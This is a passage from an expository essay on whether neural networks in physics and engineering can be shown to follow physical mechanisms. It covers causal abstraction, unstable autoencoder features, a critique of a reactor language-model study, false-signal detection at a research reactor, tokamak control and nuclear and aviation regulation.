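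Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about causal abstraction, the method of matching a network to an algorithm through swaps. They assume that

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output;
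- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, the activations for a spring identify its *k*, *m* and *x*, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover these values from both runs, calculate the correct answer after the swap, −2, and insert activations that make the network output it. Every swap then succeeds because the map, rather than the network, does the physics calculation.

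Experiments show this can happen in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible map, language models with random parameters matched an algorithm for this task in 100 per cent of swaps, though they could not do the task at all.

Karimi holds that explanations have a ground truth, which is the causal model of the relevant system, and describes research on network internals as exact causal discovery. This is compatible with the non-uniqueness results. Anyone can list the operations a network performs, but more than one short description in terms of logical steps or physical quantities can fit those operations, and a claim of physical interpretability is a description of that kind.

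Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its direction closely matched that of its partner in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30 per cent of 131,000 features were shared for a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent for a much smaller model. The TopK design, which MacMillan and Ouellette used on GraphCast, was less stable than an older one, though smaller autoencoders like theirs tended to share more of their features.

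In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average. Most features came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing unstable features hardly affected the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also spanned much the same region of activation space in each run, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A researcher who finds a cyclone feature should therefore check that it recurs in other runs. If it doesn't, the individual direction has no special status, though the region it belongs to may still be meaningful.

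### Simple maps, new cases and predictions made in advance

Forbidding complicated maps is a good reply to the theorem from supporters of causal abstraction, because little of the physics can be computed in a linear map. In the experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, linear maps reached a close match only as the language model learned the task. But restricting maps to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes disagreement over whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive, and cites small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. The number spiral in the nuclear-physics networks is another structure that no single direction captures. Parasite features show that linear maps can also be too permissive. A match is therefore more informative when the map is simple,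 but still not conclusive.

Testing on new cases is a stronger safeguard. The flexible map used by Sutter, Minder and colleagues failed on sentences with new names because it had memorised the names it was fitted on instead of finding a general mechanism. For a bearing network, engineers could fit the map on some bearings and speeds and run the swaps on others. Testing on new cases also reduces the number of competing explanations, because two that agree on all the old cases may differ on a new one.

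The third safeguard is to write down the expected result beforehand, preferably as a number. In the orbit network, copying the force from distance 2 into a run at distance 1 should move the predicted planet outwards by 0.03. If a meaningless edit were equally likely to move it by any amount from −0.05 to 0.05, it would land within 0.003 of the right value 6 per cent of the time. If the researchers made five such predictions for different distances, and the outcomes were independent, a meaningless edit would pass all five less than once in a million attempts. A parasite feature could still pass, because its errors are systematic, so researchers also need to check the range of the activations and what happens when they are removed.

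Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion by Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities and give identical predictions, and they don't see this as a problem. An explanation that lets engineers predict and control a model may likewise be good enough. This is reasonable if rival explanations give the same predictions wherever the engineers will use the model. The knock and hum explanations of the bearing network don't meet that condition, because they fit equally well on the test rig but give different predictions in the factory.

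### Finding the physics one expects

Experts look for the physics they know, and in most physical data they have many chances to find it. Suppose an analyst compares 512 activations with 20 physical quantities, which gives 10,240 correlations. Even if the activations were all noise, about 512 of those correlations would pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance. Standard statistical corrections deal with this, but they don't help when activations and physical quantities are correlated for a trivial reason, as in weather data, where almost everything follows the seasons.

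A feature can also have a good explanation even when its status is doubtful. One of Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted quite well when the feature was active, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but the other autoencoder had no similar feature. The researchers could not have learned this from the description if they had trained only one autoencoder.

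Physical formulas produce many numbers, which makes it easy to match one to a feature by chance. The CS-SHAP paper's explanation of the 360-hertz tone, for example, required twelve balls in a bearing that had nine. An analyst can check for chance matches by also testing a decoy frequency. For a nine-ball bearing whose cracked outer ring produces impacts at 107 hertz, she could calculate the rate for an imaginary ten-ball version, which is 119 hertz. If her method finds evidence for the decoy about as often as for the real rate, its matches mean little. It also helps if the person who judges whether features look physical does not know which came from the trained network and which from a random one.

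Psychology faced this problem on a larger scale when many published findings failed to replicate. Researchers responded by registering their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents those reforms as a model for research on neural networks. Preregistration would suit physical claims particularly well, because researchers can derive exact predictions from the laws before examining the network. An analyst who tests only mechanisms named in advance will not discover new physics, but she can still explore one set of data and test what she finds on another.

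### How much evidence is enough

Complete explanations of large models are not yet possible. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, which seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from a pragmatic one, which focuses on particular safety tasks. They write that methods for explaining networks have lagged behind what the networks can do, and that it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures. The field's standards are still evolving, with recent calls for claims that others can reproduce and potentially refute.

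A physical claim is usually narrower than a full account of a language model. The engineers want to know whether one diagnosis depends on one comparison of frequencies. Their network may be thousands of times smaller than a language model, and they can build test machines with known faults. They can therefore get strong evidence, but a partial account always leaves open whether the network uses a different method in some conditions.

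The list below ranks the evidence by how strongly a positive result supports the claim that a model is physically interpretable. Negative results would be ranked differently, because one clear failure of a behavioural test can refute a claim about the conditions tested, regardless of the probe results.

1. An expert finds the explanation plausible, for example because an attribution map highlights the inputs she would have chosen.
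2. The model predicts accurately on new data from familiar conditions.
3. A probe reads the physical quantity from the activations much better than it reads a control quantity, and much better than the same probe does on an untrained network.
4. The model's predictions change as physics requires when researchers alter the system, including in conditions outside the training data.
5. Changing the activations for the quantity moves the output in the right direction, while equally large changes in other directions do not.
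6. Swapping the quantity between runs gives the numerical output that the law requires. The map is simple, the activations stay within their natural range, and the researchers fixed their predictions in advance and tested them on new cases.
7. Such swaps succeed for every quantity and every link in a named mechanism, rival mechanisms fail the same tests, removing the quantities destroys the prediction, and an independent team gets the same results on a retrained model.

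## Nuclear plants and aircraft: whether safety needs physical interpretability

Regulators of nuclear plants and airliners do not ask for the strongest evidence on that list, although a wrong output there can kill people. Research on reactors has so far fallen far short of it. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether regulators should ask for it.

### Six neurons in a reactor language model

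Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, tried to trace a language model's knowledge of boiling-water reactors to individual neurons. Lee fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Google model on questions and answers that another language model had written from technical documents, keeping a fifth of the 1,304 pairs for testing. Lee then compared the final layer's activations before and after fine-tuning, picked the six neurons whose average activation had changed most, and set their activations to zero while the model answered the test questions.

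The score was BLEU, which measures how many words, and runs of up to four words, an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Model | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.027 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.150 |
| All six neurons silenced | 0.139 |
| Only neuron 1066 silenced | 0.147 |
| Only neuron 890 silenced | 0.150 |
| Only neuron 560 silenced | 0.152 |

Silencing all six neurons reduced performance by 0.011, a statistically significant drop equal to about 9 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning. Lee concludes that the neurons belong to a circuit that holds the model's reactor expertise, and that tracing expertise to such circuits could help AI meet nuclear quality standards.

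The experiment locates six neurons that fine-tuning changed and shows that the answers depend on them slightly. It doesn't show that they matter more than other neurons, because Lee reports no run with six others silenced. The final layer feeds directly into the choice of words, so disturbing almost any part of it might lower the score as much.

Nor can BLEU detect physics. Suppose the reference answer is "The pump starts when the water level in the reactor vessel falls". An answer that ends in "rises" instead shares 11 of 12 words, 10 of 11 pairs, 9 of 10 triples and 8 of 9 runs of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean,

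(11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9)<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 0.90,

out of a possible 1, for an answer that could wreck a reactor. "Low coolant triggers injection" is right and scores zero. Lee acknowledges that BLEU does not capture factual accuracy and treats it as a measure of clarity. Some of the gain from fine-tuning probably reflects length, since the average answer shrank from 71.4 words to 22.9 and BLEU penalises words that the reference lacks.

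Some of the "degraded" answers are still correct. With the six neurons silenced, the model correctly wrote that the automatic depressurization system reduces pressure in the reactor, but the answer lost details such as the conditions that trigger the system. Lee also assigns roles to neurons based on a few answers. Lee calls neuron 176 a "procedural logic neuron" because silencing it produced nonsense about when to switch from emergency procedures to severe-accident guidelines. Lee links neuron 941 to false expansions of acronyms, such as "Bushel-Wall Reactor" for BWR, but that example comes from the model before fine-tuning, which differs from the tuned model in far more than one neuron.

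Testing whether a model uses reactor physics would require naming a specific mechanism. In a boiling-water reactor, for example, steam bubbles in the core slow fewer neutrons than water does, so more steam means less power. If the circulation pumps slow down, more of the water boils and power falls. A model that used this mechanism would have activations that represent the amount of steam. Copying them from a question about faster pumps into one about slower pumps should change the answer from "falls" to "rises", provided the copied activations did not already contain the answer. If the model had only memorised "power falls when the pumps slow", its answer would not change in this way. Lee's method has no step that could distinguish these two kinds of model.

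### Finding the false signal

Attribution can be enough when a safety question concerns only the inputs. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, studied attacks in which an intruder replaces a reactor's live signals with old recordings. Using data from PUR-1, a 10-kilowatt research reactor at Purdue University, they made the reactor appear to have shut down while it was still running at high power.

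Their network receives eight signals: the neutron count, its rate of change, and the position and movement of three control rods, which absorb neutrons and so reduce power. It uses these to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead. They trained it only on normal operation, so a large prediction error suggests that the signals are no longer related in the usual way. Averaging the error over 5 and 60 seconds let them classify about 93 per cent of moments in the attack data correctly, with false alarms in less than 1 per cent of normal operation. Most misses came at the start of an attack, before the false power reading had begun to fall.

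To find the source, Dahm and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the prediction error instead of the prediction. They used the reactor's state at the start of each time window as the baseline, because average power over a year would be a poor baseline for a running reactor. If the neutron count and its rate of change both came from the same old recording, the false rate helped the network predict the false count and so lowered the error. Genuine signals mostly scored near zero. An operator can therefore see which signals belong together. This requires knowing how the output varies with the inputs, but not whether the network represents neutrons.

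Three hand-written rules add the physics afterwards. One compares each rod's position with its reported movement, another compares the neutron count with its reported rate of change, and the third flags large variations in that rate while no rod is moving. The table gives the share of suspicious moments that broke each rule.

| Falsified signals | Rod position against movement | Count against rate | Rate changes without rod movement |
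|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron count | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Count and rate | 0% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Count, rate and rod positions | 94% | 0% | 24.5% |

An intruder who falsifies the count and its rate together passes the check between them, but the readings still break the first rule if they show power falling while the rods are at rest. Like the frequency check on bearing diagnoses, these rules work whatever happens inside the network. They are less good at telling an attack from a broken sensor. A position sensor that stuck while its rod was moving would also break the first rule. Dahm and colleagues argue that faulty equipment cannot cause repeated violations, but they had no recordings of failed sensors to test this on.

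### A prediction that physicists could act on

Fusion researchers have gone further and used a network's predictions to control a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. In a tearing mode, the field lines break and reconnect, and the plasma loses heat. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, trained a network to predict tearing modes on 6,050 discharges of the DIII-D tokamak, 1,476 of which contained one. The network usually gave more than half a second's warning, which is long enough to re-aim the microwaves that heat the plasma, since that takes about 200 milliseconds.

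They then used the network in an experiment of 11 discharges. In three of them, under conditions that had earlier produced tearing modes, the control system re-aimed the microwaves when the predicted risk rose, and no tearing mode appeared. The network's predictions were correct in 9 of the 11 discharges. Both failures came at a lower plasma current, where the tearing mode was set off by a different instability that the network's inputs could not reveal.

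Farre-Kaga and colleagues used Shapley values to find what drove the predictions. A hotter core raised the predicted risk and faster plasma rotation lowered it, as physicists would expect. The analysis also suggested a new pattern, in which the predicted risk rose steadily with core electron temperature but depended little on ion temperature between 2 and 3.5 kiloelectronvolts and strongly above that.

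These scores describe a different network from the one that ran the experiment. Inputs such as heating power had dominated the original scores, so the team trained a second network on seven profiles of the plasma alone. Some of these profiles still overlap. Pressure is the product of density and temperature, so the division of credit among the three is partly arbitrary. All 11 discharges also came from one operating scenario. The team infers that high core temperature was the main cause of one tearing mode, but the scores show only that it contributed most to a predicted risk.

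The analysis is more convincing as a source of hypotheses. It suggests that heating the ions away from the centre would make the plasma more stable, which physicists can test. In AIP's *Peering inside the machine learning black box for fusion experiments* (2026), Farre-Kaga says a larger aim is to understand how the network recognises an approaching tearing mode before physics models can. Shapley values can't explain this because they don't show the steps by which the network reaches its prediction. But the control system avoided the tearing modes without anyone knowing those steps.

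### What regulators ask for

Neither the American nuclear rules nor European aviation guidance requires a model's internal steps to match a physical mechanism. Both call for documented design, testing and known operating limits, and the aviation guidance also calls for explanations suited to the people who use them.

The American rules on nuclear quality assurance are in Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, first issued in 1970. Their 18 criteria concern such things as design control, test procedures and records, which is more modest than the full traceability of a system's logic and behaviour that Lee says they mandate. A company may verify a design by reviewing it, checking it with another method of calculation, or testing it. If it relies on testing alone, it must test a prototype under the most adverse conditions in the design. Those might be the highest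 pressure and temperature for a pump, but nobody knows in advance what they are for a neural network, because it can fail in the middle of its range as well as at the edges.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were "generally sufficient" for AI, but that some areas needed clarification. (NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that the agency's website now uses that term for AI because of a presidential order.) According to Nuclear Engineering International, the assessment found the guides on safety-related software adequate for AI, though they may need a supplement.

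Dennis (2025), an NRC data scientist, describes in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* the follow-up to the assessment, which had identified 71 guides with possible gaps, for example because they assume that a person carries out some action. It recommended new guidance on four subjects: data quality, systematic testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions. New regulations were among the working group's least preferred options. Dennis also notes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers have difficulty judging whether an application is complete.

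All four subjects concern a model's inputs, its outputs, and what happens when it fails. Explainability is still under discussion. According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Dennis said that the regulations were flexible enough for AI but that verifying explainability was "a little more nuanced". *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, from the American Nuclear Society (ANS), reports a proposal for international technical guidance that might cover explainability, uncertainty and validation.

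The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which is neither a requirement nor guidance. They accept that, for many AI systems, people cannot currently see how the input leads to the output. They also state that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance, because complex systems have too many internal states. They look for safety in the system around the AI rather than requiring developers to make the AI itself interpretable. They recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, limits on the AI's outputs, independent systems that can cope if it fails, and a clear understanding of the conditions its training covered.

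How much of this a plant needs depends on what the AI does. The three regulators sort uses by the consequences of failure and by how much the AI does on its own. Engineers have time to check the output of an AI that helps them design a safety system, but they may not if the AI controls the reactor. Even a minor application can affect safety. An AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine could cause more turbine shutdowns, each of which may shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its protection systems.

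The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking how a model works. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. What is suitable depends on the audience, since a pilot has seconds to decide whether to follow a recommendation, while a certification engineer or an accident investigator can spend months on the same output. EASA also asks developers to define the conditions in which a system may operate, monitor whether its inputs stay within them, and indicate the system's confidence in its output.

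EASA's definition arguably requires explanations to be faithful, since one that only looked right to a pilot would not be "reliable". It does not require them to be in physical terms. If a landing aid found the runway by the colour of the grass beside it, an accurate report of that would still be an explanation, and it would give engineers good reason to reject the system.

### The argument from untested conditions

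One can argue that the regulators ask for too little:

1. The worst failures happen in conditions that nobody has tested.
2. Only knowing that a model follows the physical mechanism can tell engineers what it will do in those conditions.
3. Engineers must know what a model will do if safety depends on it.
4. They must therefore know that the model follows the physical mechanism.

Plenty of evidence supports the opening premise. The fusion network failed when an unfamiliar process set off the tearing mode, and bearing networks that found nearly every fault in their training data missed about half at a lower shaft speed. A reactor protection system exists to handle events that operators hope never to see. Some serious failures begin in ordinary conditions, as with the turbine maintenance, but a safety case must also account for those that begin in unusual ones.

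The claim about mechanisms also has some merit. Gambhir and colleagues point out that anyone who reads Newton's law of gravity can see that it becomes unreliable as the distance *r* approaches zero, because the force grows without limit. Someone who saw only the predictions of a network that had learned the same law would have no such warning.

But an engineer can show that a model follows a mechanism only under the conditions she tests. Suppose she swaps activations at fifty shaft speeds and finds each time that a network compares the knock rate with the speed. This gives her a better reason than accuracy alone to expect the same at a fifty-first speed, but she is still extrapolating. If the network passes the knock rate through a function that levels off at high values, it could compare rates perfectly at every speed she tried and be unable to tell them apart at higher speeds.

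The physics can also change. Water boiling on a fuel rod carries heat away effectively until the heat reaches a critical level. Above that level, a film of steam covers and insulates the rod, and the rod's temperature jumps. A model that had learned the correct law of ordinary boiling, and applied it step by step, would then badly underestimate the temperature. It would be physically interpretable, but in terms of a mechanism that no longer operated. So an engineer needs to know which mechanism applies in the untested conditions, and she cannot learn this by examining the model.

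The claim that *only* a mechanism can give information about new conditions is also too strong. Recent AI weather models have forecast record heat well, although nobody has shown that they follow the physics, and mathematicians can prove facts about some networks' outputs on inputs that nobody has tried. Without "only", the argument still gives a reason to want physical interpretability, but it doesn't show that safety requires it.

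### Trusting what works

Several philosophers, drawing mostly on examples from medicine, deny that high-stakes decisions require an account of how a model works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation. Medical theories have often been wrong, so a plausible mechanism can be a worse guide than a well-run trial. London therefore wants regulators to require evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use.

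Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified confidence in a result or protection from discrimination, and that there are often more direct ways to get it. On this view, an engineer who worries that a bearing network responds to a motor's hum should test it on machines without the hum, and she doesn't need to explain its activations first.

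In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma argue that people may trust an opaque algorithm's results if the process that produces them is reliable. In their view, evidence of reliability includes verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. They add that demanding transparency only moves the problem, because one then has to trust whatever tool makes the algorithm transparent. The parasite features and the explanations of random networks support this last point.

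No accepted theory predicts the critical heat at which steam covers a nuclear fuel rod in all the conditions that matter, so designers use formulas and tables fitted to thousands of measurements. They apply each only within its stated range of pressure and flow, and they keep a safety margin, for instance by requiring the predicted critical heat to be at least 1.3 times the rod's actual heat level. An international benchmark now tests machine-learning models on the same task, as the agendas in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* show. It would be odd to demand more physical insight from these models than from the tables they may replace, though a fitted table with few inputs is much easier to check for strange values than a neural network is.

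Testing has a limit that matters less in medicine than in a reactor. If a system fails with probability *p* each time someone calls on it, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below *p*<sub>0</sub>, one needs

(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*p*<sub>0</sub>,

without a single failure. Showing that a protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands therefore takes about 30,000 successful tests, which is feasible in simulation. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing would take three billion hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight, and retraining the network would restart the clock. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is just what the argument from untested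 conditions disputes.

Testing can't show that conventional software meets such a standard either. Engineers compensate by keeping the code simple, reviewing it line by line and sometimes proving it correct, but they can do much less of this with a large neural network. The philosophers' case is therefore strong for a system that thousands of people use every day and whose errors soon come to light, but much weaker for one that may have to work once in forty years. Nuclear safety also largely lacks the history of successful use that Durán and Jongsma appeal to, since the three regulators report little experience of AI in the field.

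### Limits and backups

Engineers can also design a plant so that its safety does not depend on the network. Suppose a network adjusts coolant flow to save electricity, and ordinary reactor calculations show that any flow between 90 and 105 per cent of normal is safe at full power. A simple device that blocks values outside that range then protects the fuel whatever the network does. The engineers still need to understand the physics of the reactor to choose the limits, but they do not need to interpret the network in physical terms.

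A backup can also reduce the risk. If a network fails once in 1,000 demands and an independent conventional system once in 10,000, both fail together only once in 10 million. That figure assumes that their failures are independent. If just 1 per cent of the network's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, both fail together about once in 100,000 demands, a hundred times as often. A false sensor signal is one such cause, and an intruder who sent both systems false signals that the reactor had shut down would defeat them together.

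Human operators are a less dependable backup than they seem. The three regulators warn that operators may come to trust an AI system that is nearly always right and stop checking it. Limits on output also do not help when the danger is a missing output. For example, a monitoring network that fails to report a cracked bearing is still within its permitted range.

The remaining applications are those in which the network must act before anyone can check it, no simpler system could prevent the harm, and tests cannot cover the conditions. Here the third premise holds, and engineers do have to know what the network will do. The three regulators think it would be very difficult to justify using AI at all where the consequences of failure are so high, though they expect that better verification methods may come. Evidence of physical interpretability could become part, but not all, of such a method.

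### Readable models and surrogates

Rudin (2019) prefers models that people can read, such as a short list of rules, to trusting a black box or trying to explain it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. Users can't easily tell when the explanation is wrong. Rudin maintains that for data with meaningful inputs, a readable model is often just as accurate. In one of her examples, a model of three short rules predicts whether people will be arrested again about as well as a proprietary system widely used in American courts.

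The river and bearing results partly support her claim. A readable river model has matched neural networks, but on one set of bearings a neural network clearly beat the simpler classifier. It is also doubtful how far the claim extends to raw vibration signals or camera images, where no single measurement means much.

A rule can be readable without being physical. One example is "If there is a hum, report a crack", although its readability would let a maintenance engineer see at once what was wrong with it. Rudin's definition of an interpretable model also allows for physical constraints from the relevant field. A list of rules that compared the measured knock rate with the calculated one would meet all three conditions for physical interpretability, and an engineer could confirm this by reading it.

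Readability matters less for a surrogate of a trusted simulator, as Gambhir and colleagues argue, provided that users know the range in which the surrogate is valid. In aviation, for example, a collision-avoidance system designed for drones chooses its advice from a table of about 2 gigabytes. The table is too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks totalling about 3 megabytes to imitate it. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked such networks with a program that proves statements about every input in a region. They proved, for example, that a network will not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within given ranges of distance and speed.

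A proof of this kind covers infinitely many situations that nobody has tested, and it requires no understanding of the activations. But it establishes only the statements that someone thought to write down, and it becomes much harder to produce as networks grow. A proof about the network also cannot correct a mistake in the table.

A surrogate's range of validity needs as much care as the surrogate itself. If a reactor surrogate is trained on pressures from 60 to 80 bar and coolant flows from 50 to 100 per cent, its training data may still include no case with 80 bar and 50 per cent flow together. With twenty inputs, most combinations will be missing. Engineers can have the plant's computer measure how far each new input lies from the training data and run the original simulator when the distance is too large. A model trained on measurements from a real machine has no simulator to fall back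 on, and Rudin's advice matters most in that case.
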